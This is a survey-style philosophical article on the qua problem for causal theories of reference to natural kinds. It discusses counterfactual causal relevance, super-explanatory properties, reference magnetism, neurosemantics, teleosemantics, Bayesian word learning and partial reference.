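In *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, Deutsch (2021, in print 2023) argued that the problem is an illusion, without appealing to an ability to recognise the kind. He used Miller's example of someone pouring hot acid into a glass beaker, which breaks. The liquid's heat broke the glass, not its acidity, and nobody finds this mysterious. Similarly, suppose that Adam meets a strange large creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". According to Deutsch, the creature's being an elephant caused him to say this, not its being loud or a mammal. Deutsch accepts that a full causal account would mention that Adam wanted to name something, but he denies that reference requires any particular intention or description.

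Papic points out that Deutsch never says what makes a property causally relevant. She supplies a counterfactual account, which she thinks he would accept because the philosophers he draws on discuss accounts of that sort. Suppose that an event *c*, which has the property F, causes an event *e*, which has the property G. Then:

- F is causally relevant if *e* would not have been G had *c* not been F.
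- F is causally irrelevant if *e* would still have been G had *c* not been F.

| | A relevant property | An irrelevant property |
|---|---|---|
| The beaker | Had the liquid been cold, the glass would not have broken. | Had the liquid not been acidic, the glass would still have broken. |
| The naming | Had the creature not been an elephant, Adam would not have said "I dub this an 'elephant'". | Had the creature not been loud, Adam would still have said it. |

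Papic's main objection is that many properties pass this test, whereas a word needs exactly one referent. The beaker broke partly because of its shape, the thickness of its glass and the air pressure in the room, which is not a problem because a breakage can have several causes. But Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world. Its size and location are therefore causally relevant too, yet "elephant" doesn't refer to either.

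Deutsch might say that being an elephant was *the* cause and everything else was a background condition, just as people usually say that a candle caused a house fire and don't mention the oxygen. Papic replies that which factor counts as the cause depends on the interests of whoever is asking, so it can't provide an objective basis for reference.

He might instead consider only the kinds the sample belongs to, although Papic thinks he would first have to explain what makes the elephant the sample. That would exclude its size and location, but not the kind mammal. If the creature had not been a mammal, it would not have been an elephant, and Adam would presumably not have spoken, so being a mammal passes the same test as being an elephant. The beaker case is different because a liquid can be hot without being acidic, but nothing can be an elephant without being a mammal.

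A better test would also include mammals that are not elephants, as Miller does with marsupials. If Adam had met a deer, he might have walked on, so being a mammal was not enough to make him speak. An Asian elephant would have made him speak just as an African one would. Some philosophers of causation say that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, specific enough to produce it but no more specific than necessary. By that standard, being an elephant looks like a better candidate for the cause than being a mammal or an African elephant.

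But this works only if nothing except an elephant would have made Adam speak. He presumably spoke because the creature was strange and large, and a rhinoceros would have been both. Papic imagines that Adam had already decided to use the word for the next animal he saw, in which case a mouse would have had the same effect. Calling the effect different because Adam would have named mice describes it in terms of what the word refers to, which is what the causal account was supposed to explain. Miller's theory is better than Deutsch's here because it takes the effect to be an ability, and a mouse would have given Adam a different one.

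Papic also argues that Adam's intentions are causally relevant, because he would not have named the elephant if he had only wanted to hunt it. She asks why, if intentions are among the causes of a naming, their content shouldn't determine the referent, as hybrid theorists hold. Deutsch has a partial answer. An intention to name *something* is the same whether the word ends up referring to elephants or to mammals, so it could be necessary for naming without selecting the kind. But an intention to name a *species* could select it. Causal relevance alone gives Deutsch no reason to exclude such intentions, and without them it doesn't select the kind.

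### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen accepts that several properties of a cat may cause someone to name it, and then asks which property explains the others. He takes this idea from *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* (Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau, 2020), which argues that a kind typically has a core property that unifies it and is essential to it. This super-explanatory property explains most of the kind's other common properties and why they occur together. For water, it is the molecular structure, which explains water's boiling point, its freezing point and why so much dissolves in it. For animals, Godman and colleagues think it is the history of descent. Reinikainen adds the animal's genetic material and the environment in which it grew up.

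Suppose someone notices that an animal has whiskers, hunts and is cute, and names it "cat". Being a cat explains these properties, but they don't explain why the animal is a cat, since a tiger cub has them too. Reinikainen concludes that "cat" refers to the kind and not to things with whiskers. The word also applies to another animal if it has roughly the same genetic material and ancestry, even if it has no whiskers.

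This gives a definite meaning to the phrase "same kind", which Kripke and Putnam had left open. Putnam imagined finding animals on Mars that look exactly like tigers but have a silicon-based chemistry. He thought that whether they were tigers would depend on the context. Reinikainen says they would not be tigers, even if they would serve a zoo's purposes equally well.

An anonymous reviewer of his paper objected that being a feline or a mammal also explains many of a cat's properties. Reinikainen's answer uses nested sets. Let A be the set of all the perceivable properties of the particular cat. Let C, F and M be the properties in A that being a cat, being a feline and being a mammal explain. Whatever being a mammal explains about the cat, being a feline explains too, and whatever being a feline explains, being a cat explains. But being a cat also explains some properties that the wider kinds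 do not. So:

M ⊂ F ⊂ C ⊆ A

Reinikainen counts a property as super-explanatory if it explains the vast majority of what is in A. He claims that being a cat meets this condition, and that being a feline or a mammal is excluded because it explains too little of what people see when they look at a cat. If he is right, he has solved a problem that no number of further samples could solve.

The difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to narrower kinds. Suppose the cat is Siamese. Being Siamese explains everything that being a cat does, and also the blue eyes and dark ears. This particular cat's genome would explain even more. If the namer can perceive 20 properties, being a mammal might explain 8 of them, being a feline 14, being a cat 18 and being Siamese all 20.

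| Share of the properties that a kind must explain | Kinds that qualify |
|---|---|
| 95% | Siamese cats |
| 90% | Siamese cats, cats |
| 70% | Siamese cats, cats, felines |
| 40% | Siamese cats, cats, felines, mammals |

No threshold leaves cats as the only candidate. Reinikainen could add that the word refers to the *widest* kind that qualifies, which would give the right answer for any threshold above 70% and up to 90%. But he would then need a reason to choose a threshold in that range and a way of counting properties, since "long white whiskers" could be one property or three. He asks in a footnote whether a set of perceived properties might have more than one super-explanatory property. He leaves this for further study but thinks there is only one in the case of cats.

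Multiple grounding strengthens his position. If people also apply the word to tabbies and Persians, the samples no longer all have blue eyes, and they are no longer all Siamese. Reinikainen uses a similar idea to explain how people name wider kinds. The reviewer had worried that his theory would make this impossible without a description. Reinikainen replies that someone who calls members of many different species "animals" perceives a set of properties that being an animal explains best. On this account, people can name cats before they have any word for animals, so there is no regress.

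The samples have to be varied. Someone who has seen only cats, dogs and horses will have noticed that they all have fur, and being a mammal explains this better than being an animal does. To name animals, she would also need to see some frogs and beetles. Someone who has seen only an echidna could not name monotremes this way, though she could do so with a description, which Reinikainen allows for some terms. His theory is therefore most plausible as an account of what a word refers to *by default*, when the namer has nothing more specific in mind.

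### What the namer could perceive

If the referent depends on what the namer perceived, it depends on something about her as well as on the sample. Reinikainen sometimes writes of the properties that the speaker perceived and sometimes of those that were perceivable, and these can determine different referents. Suppose a man glimpses a cat at dusk and makes out only four legs, a tail and a way of moving. Being a feline might explain almost all of these properties, so his word might refer to felines. If a woman named the same cat while it sat on her lap, her word would refer to cats, but people do not usually think that a word's reference depends on how well the namer could see the sample.

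Using the perceivable properties avoids this result, but we then have to say who must be able to perceive them. A dog can smell things about a cat that no person can. The natural answer is that human senses determine which properties count. The word's reference then still depends on what sort of perceiver the namer is, though not on what one person glimpsed.

This doesn't turn the view into a hybrid theory, because an animal's whiskers can affect someone's eyes whether or not she describes it as whiskered. But if perceiving whiskers means representing them *as* whiskers, the namer's perception is already about something, and the theory hasn't explained how. Reinikainen can avoid this problem by considering only which features of the cat affected the namer's senses. Either way, the sample alone doesn't determine what the word refers to, so anyone trying to work that out later would need to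 know which features the namer could detect as well as which animal she saw.

Reinikainen admits his proposal does not explain why people name whole things rather than time-slices of them. A cat and a time-slice of it would presumably have the same effects on the namer, so comparing their effects cannot show which one she named. He hopes there is a separate causal solution, and suggests that Deutsch may be right to treat this as part of a more general problem about causation.

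Miller offers an answer for names. Someone who names George acquires a disposition to think "George" when she meets George, and not when she meets a time-slice of him. She also meets a time-slice whenever she meets George, but her disposition can't be tied to that one slice, because she will still think "George" tomorrow, when it no longer exists. Her disposition could be tied to a whole series of slices, though some philosophers believe that a person is such a series.

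### Witches, fish and lead

On Reinikainen's view, a word for an observable kind fails to refer when nothing explains why the samples are alike. He imagines that many people accused of witchcraft really had strange powers, which came from Martian technology they had found and kept secret. He suggests that we might then say that witches were real and that everyone had been wrong about the source of their powers. If so, the false stories about the Devil are not what stops "witch" from referring. He warns against relying too much on such examples, and he doesn't know how much similarity a kind requires. The accused were alike in some ways, since most were women and other people treated all of them as witches.

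Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, raise the harder case of fish. They argue against all theories on which the essences of kinds fix reference, and point out that fish are so diverse that they may have no essence in common. If Reinikainen appeals to ancestry, "fish" would also refer to elephants and people, because they too descend from the common ancestor of all fish. If he appeals to bodies suited to swimming, the word would also refer to whales. And if nothing explains what fish have in common, "fish" refers to nothing, like "witch".

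Iikawa and Sasaki, following Crane, also object that such theories assume a single hierarchy of natural kinds. Some scientific kinds do not fit into one. Newtonian fluids, for example, whose viscosity stays the same however fast they flow, belong to both physics and chemistry. Reinikainen has a better answer to this objection, because he can compare how much each kind explains without putting them all into one hierarchy. For example, being a Newtonian fluid explains only how water flows, not why it is transparent or what dissolves in it.

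In 2025 Schloeder raised a further objection to Miller, Deutsch and Reinikainen, based on the discovery of isotopes. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that some substances differed in atomic weight but could not be told apart by any chemical test. One of them, then called Radium G, was chemically indistinguishable from lead, but its calculated weight was 206.0 and the listed weight of lead was 207.1. Soddy described such substances sometimes as one element and sometimes as different elements. His colleague Alexander Russell thought that Radium G was not lead. Chemists spoke both ways for about ten years before they settled on "isotopes" of one element, and Schloeder finds no sign that they debated which was correct. He argues that if the original samples had fixed what "lead" referred to, there would have been a fact about whether Radium G was lead, and chemists should have tried to discover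 it.

Reinikainen's theory does imply that there was such a fact. The number of protons in lead explains nearly all the properties that people could perceive in the first samples, while a difference of half a per cent in atomic weight explains almost none of them, so Radium G was lead. The lack of debate is only weak evidence against this, because chemists may not have cared what the word had meant before. Schloeder replies that if chemists had adopted Russell's usage, they would have changed a fact to suit themselves, which is bad science. But they would only have changed the meaning of "lead", and could still have stated every fact about the protons and weight of Radium G in other words.

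### Natural properties and eligible referents

David Lewis discussed a selecting factor that lies in the world rather than in the namer. He was responding to Putnam, who argued, roughly, that whatever the world is like, there is almost always some way of assigning referents to a theory's words that makes the whole theory true. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis called this conclusion incredible and compared it to a proof that there are no people. His solution was that some properties are more *natural* than others, which makes them more eligible as referents. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, illustrate the idea with being negatively charged, which Lewis would consider much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

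This is not a causal theory. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Lewis on magnetism*, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances two aims, making the sentences that speakers accept true and giving their words natural referents. (Philosophers often call this "reference magnetism". Schwarz had argued in *Against Magnetism* (2013) that there is no evidence that Lewis himself ever believed it. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree.)

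Naturalness mainly helps rule out strange candidates, such as arbitrary sets of animals or "quindividuals" made from parts of two people. It helps much less in choosing between elephants and mammals, because both are reasonable kinds. The sentences that people accept could decide between them. If people accept "dogs are not elephants", then "elephant" can't refer to all mammals without making that sentence false. But such sentences amount to a description of elephants, and the first person to name elephants may not yet accept any of them.

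The main objection is that naturalness is hard to measure. Lewis thought that the properties of fundamental physics were the most natural, and that other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these would be. A definition of "elephant" in terms of charge and mass would be extremely long. Nobody could check that it was shorter than the definition of some strange rival, so it is hard to be confident that being an elephant is the more natural property.

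In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Robert Williams considers three ways to make the view more credible. The first is to count some large-scale properties as perfectly natural too. The second is to treat "more natural than" as a basic relation, so that naturalness no longer depends on the length of definitions. The third is to measure eligibility from a more parochial starting point than physics. If we start from zoologists' categories, "elephant" is easy to define, but a creature with different interests could start from other categories and rank the candidates differently.

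## Theories on which learning or function selects the kind

A creature's starting categories depend on how it learns and on what its senses evolved to do. Some philosophers use these factors to explain which kind a word refers to. On their view, a word names echidnas because of how its first user learned to tell animals apart, or because of what that ability is for. She doesn't need a description of echidnas. The word also doesn't refer to everything that helped cause her utterance, because only some of those causes shaped the ability or matter to its function.

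### Recognising gold and recognising a gleam

In 1998 Jessica Brown argued that people who know no science can name a natural kind because they can recognise it. Miller had also relied on such an ability, but Brown took up a difficulty about what it is an ability to recognise. People recognise gold by how it looks, so a theory must explain why they have an ability to recognise gold and not merely a yellow gleam.

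One way to tell the two abilities apart is to ask what people would count as a mistake. Suppose they call a lump of pyrite, or fool's gold, "gold". If they could recognise only the gleam, they would have nothing to correct, because pyrite does gleam. If they take the word back when the lump shatters under a hammer, the gleam was only their evidence, and the word referred to the stuff that usually produces it. The same test suggests that the word refers to gold rather than to the image gold forms on the retina, because people withdraw the word even though pyrite forms much the same image.

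Brown also argued that people can still have the ability to recognise a kind when a duplicate such as XYZ exists, if none of the duplicate is around. Someone can recognise her neighbour even if he has a twin abroad whom she would mistake for him.

If people's surroundings help to determine which kind they can recognise, nested kinds become harder to separate. Suppose that only short-beaked echidnas live in a woman's region. She can reliably recognise echidnas there, and short-beaked echidnas just as reliably, because they are the same animals. We can't tell from her successes which of the two abilities she has. Her reaction to a long-beaked echidna might show it, but then her disposition to generalise in one way and not another selects the kind, and we would want to know where that disposition came from.

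### What a brain cell is tuned to

Penelope Maddy had already suggested, in *How the Causal Theorist Follows a Rule* (1984), that the speaker's brain determines which kind a word names. She asked how someone can name a triangle rather than its corners when she is in contact with both. As Jutronić explains it, Maddy's answer relies on cell assemblies, groups of neurons that come to work together through repeated experience. Someone who keeps seeing triangles first develops an assembly that responds to the top corner, then assemblies for the base angles, and finally a larger one that responds to whole triangles. Before the larger assembly exists, a triangle causes only a brief and chaotic burst of activity, but afterwards the person sees it as a unit. When she names it, her brain connects an assembly that responds to the sample with one that responds to the word. The word names triangles if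 the assembly that responds to the sample is the one for whole triangles.

Kusch objected that Maddy didn't explain how these brain events relate to mental states. He thought she would have to reduce mental states to brain events or deny that mental states exist, and he disliked both options. Jutronić replied that Maddy clearly prefers reduction. Maddy required only that triangles produce one type of activity in each person, not that everyone's triangle assembly be physically alike.

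Even if Maddy is right about this, she explains which assembly a word is connected to better than she explains what the assembly is *about*. A person's echidna assembly may also respond to a hedgehog in poor light. It may then have correctly detected a small spiny animal or wrongly detected an echidna, and the wiring is the same either way. It is also unclear why an assembly should be about things in the world rather than the retinal patterns they produce. A triangle assembly responds to a triangle only when there is a suitable pattern on the retina, so it responds to the pattern at least as reliably as to the triangle.

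Dan Ryder's theory does better on both points, because it also uses the history of the cell. He published it in 2004 under the name SINBAD, for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites". Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Applied to horses, the theory works like this:

1. One dendrite of a cell receives signals that depend on an animal's mane, another receives signals that depend on its hooves, and a third receives signals that depend on the sounds it makes.
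2. Each dendrite adjusts until its contribution to the cell's firing is close to the contributions of the others.
3. The dendrites can go on matching each other only if the things that affect them are correlated. Manes, hooves and neighing are correlated because there are horses.
4. The cell therefore comes to fire when a horse is nearby, and can help other cells to predict hooves from a neigh.

Ryder calls horses the *source* of this correlation, and he thinks the cell represents that source. This is also how he chooses between horses and animals. Animals share more abstract properties, such as moving spontaneously, which go together for a different and more ancient evolutionary reason. The cell represents horses if it settled because manes go with neighing, and animals if it settled because of the properties typical of animals in general.

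Ryder avoids the threshold that caused trouble for Reinikainen, because he asks which correlations actually trained the cell. That question may not always have a single answer. A cell could settle partly because manes correlate with neighing and partly because four legs correlate with hair, and Ryder's claim covers only cells whose content is determinate.

The retinal image is harder to rule out as the referent. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, considers theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to indicate. A horse detector is useful only because it responds to local signs of horses, such as shapes and sounds, so these signs helped to cause its selection just as horses did. Ryder reports that Fred Dretske, who had proposed such a theory, agreed in correspondence that he had difficulty explaining how anyone represents anything at a distance.

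Ryder's solution is to consider what the whole network is for. He thinks natural selection favoured it because it predicts well, and that it predicts well because the world contains kinds. He understands kinds much as Godman and colleagues do, as sets of properties that occur together for a reason, and he includes screwdrivers, whose properties go together because of what people use them for. The cell represents the horse because the horse explains why manes go with neighing. The horse's image on the retina doesn't explain this, and neither do all of the horse's effects on the sense organs taken together, because the correlation among those effects is what needs explaining.

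### Whether the function does any work

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, admires Ryder's account of how cells learn but thinks its appeal to evolution is redundant. A cell that responds to horses might have come to respond to cows instead if its random initial connections had been different. It would have predicted just as well, so its function of predicting can't explain why it represents horses. Usher concludes that the cell represents horses simply because it interacted with horses and came to respond to them.

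Usher is right that the function doesn't select horses over cows, but Ryder can leave that choice to the cell's history. Ryder's dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), treats the cortex as a model-building machine, and holds that a model's content depends on both the machine's design principles and its interaction with the environment. The design makes the cell a detector of sources of correlation, and the history determines which source it detects. Ryder needs the function to settle the first point, and Usher's objection is about the second. The history therefore doesn't select the referent by itself. To identify the referent, one would also have to know that the cell is for detecting sources of correlation, which is already some information about the sort of thing it represents.

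Usher proposes a theory that doesn't appeal to functions. A mental symbol represents an item if the item causes it and, among the candidates, shares the most *mutual information* with it, a measure of how much learning about one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The theory handles some nested kinds well. If a cell fires for horses and for no other animal, knowing whether it is firing reduces uncertainty about whether a horse is present more than it reduces uncertainty about whether an animal is present.

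Retinal patterns are a serious problem for this theory, however. Suppose that a horse affects the cell only by way of the senses, so that horse → sensory effects → cell. By a standard theorem of information theory (the data-processing inequality), the cell can't then share more information with the horse than with the sensory effects:

I(horse; cell) ≤ I(sensory effects; cell)

The theorem never favours horses as the concept's referent. Ryder raises a related objection to all theories on which a symbol represents whatever it varies with most closely. On such theories, a symbol for gold would have to mean gold-in-good-light, because it would vary more closely with that than with gold. Usher could allow only ordinary kinds as candidates, and he does compare horses only with the other kinds the network knows. Ryder would call this ad hoc, because a theory of content is supposed to explain why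 people represent those kinds.

A theory that relies on history has difficulty when learning continues. Usher describes an experiment in which some neurons in a monkey's brain responded to cats at first, but to animals with long legs after the monkey learned a new task. If past interactions fix the content, the neurons should still represent cats, since most of their past interactions were with cats. A defender of the theory could say that the latest training counts most, but Usher replies that this would concede his point, because the latest training seems to matter only through what the neurons now respond to. A better reply might be that each period of training can ground the neurons anew, as repeated contact with the island did for "Madagascar". There would then be a time when the neurons represent neither kind determinately.

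### What perception is for

Theories on which content depends on function are called *teleosemantic*. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander defends a version limited to perception. By a function she means what natural selection favoured a system for doing. Jutronić gives her central definition, which in slightly simpler words is:

A perceptual state R has the content *there's C* if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to Cs, in virtue of their being C.

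Frogs snap at flies and at other small, dark, moving things. Frogs that caught flies survived, but their eyes responded only to a fly's size, darkness and movement. On Neander's definition, a frog's perceptual state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, rather than a fly or food.

Neander needs a further condition to exclude the retinal image. Let C be the thing in front of the frog and Q the pattern it causes on the retina. The state represents C rather than Q if two things are true:

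- The system evolved to respond to Qs *as a means of* responding to Cs.
- It did not evolve to respond to Cs as a means of responding to Qs.

The frog's visual system uses the shadow on the retina to respond to the thing that cast it, not the other way round. A fly's nutritional value has no effect on the frog's eye, so the words "in virtue of their being C" rule out food as what the state represents, even if the frog responds to small dark things as a means of getting food.

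Other teleosemantic theories have more trouble ruling out food as what the frog's signal represents. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal represents what it must correspond to for the system that uses it to do its job. The frog's stomach needs flies, so the signal represents flies. Usher, drawing on objections by Jerry Fodor and Nicholas Agar, replies that the stomach would do equally well with any nutrient, and that being a fly is as incidental to its success as being a dark dot. The qua problem thus arises for functions as it does for causes. Neander avoids it by adding a causal requirement to the function. Usher directs his objections at the more ambitious theories and does not dispute modest ones about innate perceptual abilities.

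The question is then how modest a theory can be and still explain words like "rabbit". In 1990, Sterelny suggested that functions could fix the content of perception and that other concepts could be built on this. He noted that human colour vision tracks the stable colour of surfaces despite changes in the light, so a perceptual state can represent red even though a particular shade at a particular intensity caused it. In the second edition of their textbook, he and Devitt proposed that a grounding is in rabbits, rather than mammals, if it involves a perceptual state with the function of representing rabbits. Jutronić thinks this is the most promising direction for a solution, and more so since Neander's book.

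But Neander's definition makes their proposal harder to accept. If a frog's state doesn't represent flies, because only their size, colour and movement affect its eyes, then a person's visual state should represent a long-eared, hopping shape rather than a rabbit. Evolution also couldn't have given the first Europeans to see an echidna a state with the function of representing echidnas, since their ancestors had never met one. Neander calls the step from simple perception to sophisticated thought the "ramping-up problem". She suggests that the mind might average the shapes of many cows or many carrots. That could explain how someone comes to recognise cows, but then learning, and no longer evolution alone, would have to select the kind.

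### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

A thousand echidnas do not rule out monotremes, but they can make monotremes much less likely to be what a word means. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory of how people learn words. A learner starts with a set of candidate kinds and a *prior* for each, the probability she gives it before seeing any examples. She also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If a kind has 40 members, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being picked. The probability of n particular examples, given that the word names the kind h, is therefore:

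P(examples | h) = (1/size of h)ⁿ if h contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

Smaller kinds make the same examples more probable, and their advantage grows exponentially with n, the number of examples. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. A kind's *posterior*, its probability after seeing the examples, is its prior times the probability of the examples given that kind, divided by the sum of these products for all the kinds.

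Suppose that someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep". The sizes and priors below are invented for illustration.

| What "fep" might name | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Dogs | 40 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Animals | 400 | 0.2 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

After one example, Dalmatians score 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01, dogs score 0.7 × 1/40 = 0.0175 and animals score 0.2 × 1/400 = 0.0005. Dogs lead because of their high prior. After three examples, Dalmatians score 0.1 × (1/10)³ = 0.0001 and dogs only about 0.00001. All three candidates remain possible, but three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the examples were drawn from all dogs.

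Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason like this. They showed 22 adults one or three photographs of things with a made-up name, and asked them to find the others with that name among 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. In one experiment with 36 children aged 3 and 4, an experimenter named either one toy three times or three similar toys once each, then asked about each of ten other toys. The table shows how often people applied the word to other things.

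| | Same narrow kind (such as Dalmatians) | Same middle kind (other dogs) | Same wide kind (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three examples of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example named three times | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three examples of one narrow kind | 94% | 5 or 6% | 0% |

Two more examples of the same narrow kind made both groups much less willing to extend the word. Varied examples had the opposite effect. Adults who saw three different sorts of dog chose 91% of the other dogs but 4% of the other animals, and those who saw three different animals chose 87% of the other animals.

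The children's results also bear on Reinikainen's conjecture that early speakers would naturally have named kinds at the level of "dog". After one example, children extended the word to other dogs far less often than adults did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults' strong preference for this level comes from experience with words. If so, the preference can't explain how the first words got their reference.

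The size principle works only if the learner takes the examples to be a random sample of the kind. Xu and Tenenbaum describe another study in which an experimenter named one object and then offered the child a sticker for finding two more. Children picked very similar objects, which the experimenter confirmed were right. They ended up with nearly the same labelled examples as when the experimenter chose all three, but they applied the word more widely, and so did adults. This makes sense because a child who wants to be sure of the sticker will pick Dalmatians whether the word names Dalmatians or dogs. In the worked example, every kind that contains the Dalmatians would have a likelihood of 1, so the probabilities would stay at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 however many Dalmatians the child found.

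The result also depends on which kinds the learner considers. Without "Dalmatians" on her list, she would be more than 99.9% sure after three Dalmatians that "fep" names dogs. If the list included Dalmatians and also the set of just these three animals, with a prior of 0.01 taken from the share for animals, that set would have a probability of about 0.77 after three examples. She would then be unlikely to apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who gave equal priors to every possible set would always favour the set of examples she had already seen, and would never generalise.

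Candidates of the same size keep the relative probabilities they started with. If every Dalmatian in the learner's world wears a red collar, and no other animal does, then no number of Dalmatians will show whether the concept refers to Dalmatians or to red-collared animals. (Goal misgeneralisation, in which an artificial agent learns to pursue something its designers did not intend, arises from a similar coincidence in training.) The size principle also does not exclude retinal images if there is one type of image for each dog. Xu and Tenenbaum's learner chooses objects over images because all the candidates on her list are sets of objects.

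Working out what a word means is also different from giving it a meaning. The size principle assumes that the examples are drawn from the things the word already applies to. Someone naming echidnas for the first time has no such set to sample from. A defender can answer that the namer is forming a concept from the animals she has met, and that her new word takes its reference from that concept. On this view, the size principle describes part of how the concept forms. Whether she is right that her samples are random would then matter little compared with which kinds she was prepared to consider.

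### Whether a prior is a sortal in disguise

Hybrid theorists may take this to vindicate their view that a namer must think of Nana as an animal, which rules out heads and time-slices. Xu and Tenenbaum's learner also rules these out, by giving them a prior of zero. The children seem to have used something like a criterion of identity too. When an experimenter named one toy three times, the children didn't treat it as three examples, so they must have kept track of it as the same toy.

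Defenders can reply that a prior need not be a description that the learner holds. Xu and Tenenbaum do not claim that people consciously consider a list of kinds, or that the brain stores explicit probabilities. They built their model's list from adults' judgments of how similar pairs of objects were. A computer grouped similar objects into nested clusters and gave a higher prior to clusters that stood out more from their surroundings. Dogs, for example, got a prior more than five times that of the slightly smaller cluster of dogs with a lot of white on them. With this prior alone, the model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' choices. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior for kinds such as dogs by ten. The model fitted the children's choices about equally well without this adjustment.

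A preference for distinctive clusters applies to peppers and trucks as well as to dogs, so it is much less specific than the thought that something is an animal. It may also avoid the regress that arose for hybrid theories, because a tendency to group similar things can be a feature of how a brain works and, unlike a description, doesn't have to refer to anything.

This reply explains the tendency better than it explains the list of kinds. Xu and Tenenbaum treat word learning as mapping words onto concepts that the learner mostly has already. If the learner already has a concept of dogs, something must have made it a concept of dogs and not of mammals. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that learners might acquire the structure of the list by a further statistical inference that compares different ways of organising the objects they have seen. Even then, the learner would need to pick out objects and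 notice some of their features before making this comparison.

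## Theories on which reference stays partly unsettled

Several philosophers think that a word's groundings often fit two or more kinds equally well, and that a later theory or decision settles which one it refers to, if anything does. For example, a woman who has met only short-beaked echidnas may never have done or thought anything that bears on whether her word for them also covers long-beaked ones. If these philosophers are right, causal theorists don't need a selecting factor that always leaves exactly one candidate. But they would have to explain how people can say anything true with a word whose referent is unsettled.

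### Two masses for one word

Hartry Field (1973) gave such an explanation in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*. His example is the word "mass" in Newton's physics. In relativity theory, two quantities share the role that mass had for Newton. A body's proper mass, m₀, is the same however fast the body moves. Its relativistic mass, m, grows with its speed v (c is the speed of light):

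m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, far too little for Newton to have noticed.

Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. Both beliefs were central to his physics, and nothing in his use of "mass" favours one quantity over the other. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that Newtonians' "mass" *partially referred* to both.

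Field evaluates a sentence containing such a word by considering every way of assigning each term just one of the things it partially refers to. The sentence is true if it is true on all these assignments, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise.

| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth has more mass than the Moon. | true | true | true |
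| A body loses mass as it speeds up. | false | false | false |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass does not depend on its speed. | false | false | false |

The last sentence joins the two before it, and it is false because no single quantity makes both of them true, although neither is false on its own. Newton's mechanics as a whole can therefore be false even though people used it to say many true things.

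Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that physicists seem to have since replaced relativistic mass with rest mass (another name for proper mass), which he regards as the Newtonian notion. But they can still calculate relativistic mass. Their preference for one convention is not evidence that Newton was talking about proper mass in 1687, unless later usage can settle what earlier words referred to.

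Devitt brought partial reference into the causal theory in 1981. As Raatikainen (2021) explains in *Natural kind terms again*, a term might partially refer to several kinds at first and become more determinate as people ground it again. Suppose "echidna" partially refers to echidnas and to monotremes. Then "Echidnas lay eggs" is true, and "The platypus is an echidna" is neither true nor false. But if mammals are also a candidate, "Echidnas lay eggs" is no longer true. If every kind that fits the groundings counts, hardly anything people say about echidnas will be true or false. So a selecting factor is still needed under Field's definition, though it has less to do. Further groundings in echidnas would not remove that need.

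It is also unclear how often scientific terms are like "mass". Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. We could define water as the stuff in lakes or as the stuff that falls as rain, and both definitions would pick out the same stuff. "Mass" is a problem because the two main assumptions that might define it are true of different things.

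### Different uses, different referents

Philip Kitcher thinks that each use of a scientific word usually has a definite referent, but that different uses of the same word can refer to different things. His best-known example is "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for a gas he produced in the 1770s by heating red mercury oxide. Priestley took the gas to be air that had lost its phlogiston. When he used the phrase for whatever fitted that description, he referred to nothing. But when he reported how light his chest felt after breathing the gas, he was referring to what he had inhaled, which was oxygen.

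Kitcher (1982), in *Genes*, builds a general theory on this idea. To find out what a speaker referred to, we look for the best explanation of why she said what she did. The explanation will lead back, perhaps through other speakers, to an *initiating event*, in which someone either was in causal contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever satisfied a description. The *reference potential* of a word is the set of events that could initiate its uses, given how the speakers are disposed to talk. New discoveries add events to this set and remove others, so a word's reference potential can change gradually until none of the original events remain.

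Kitcher thinks that scientists try to follow three maxims: Conformity (refer to what others refer to), Naturalism (refer to natural kinds) and Clarity (refer to what you can specify). The maxims can conflict. Two chemists could write the same sentence describing a substance but intend different things by it. One might be hoping to pick out a natural kind, and would drop the description if it failed to do so, while the other might mean whatever fits the description, natural kind or not.

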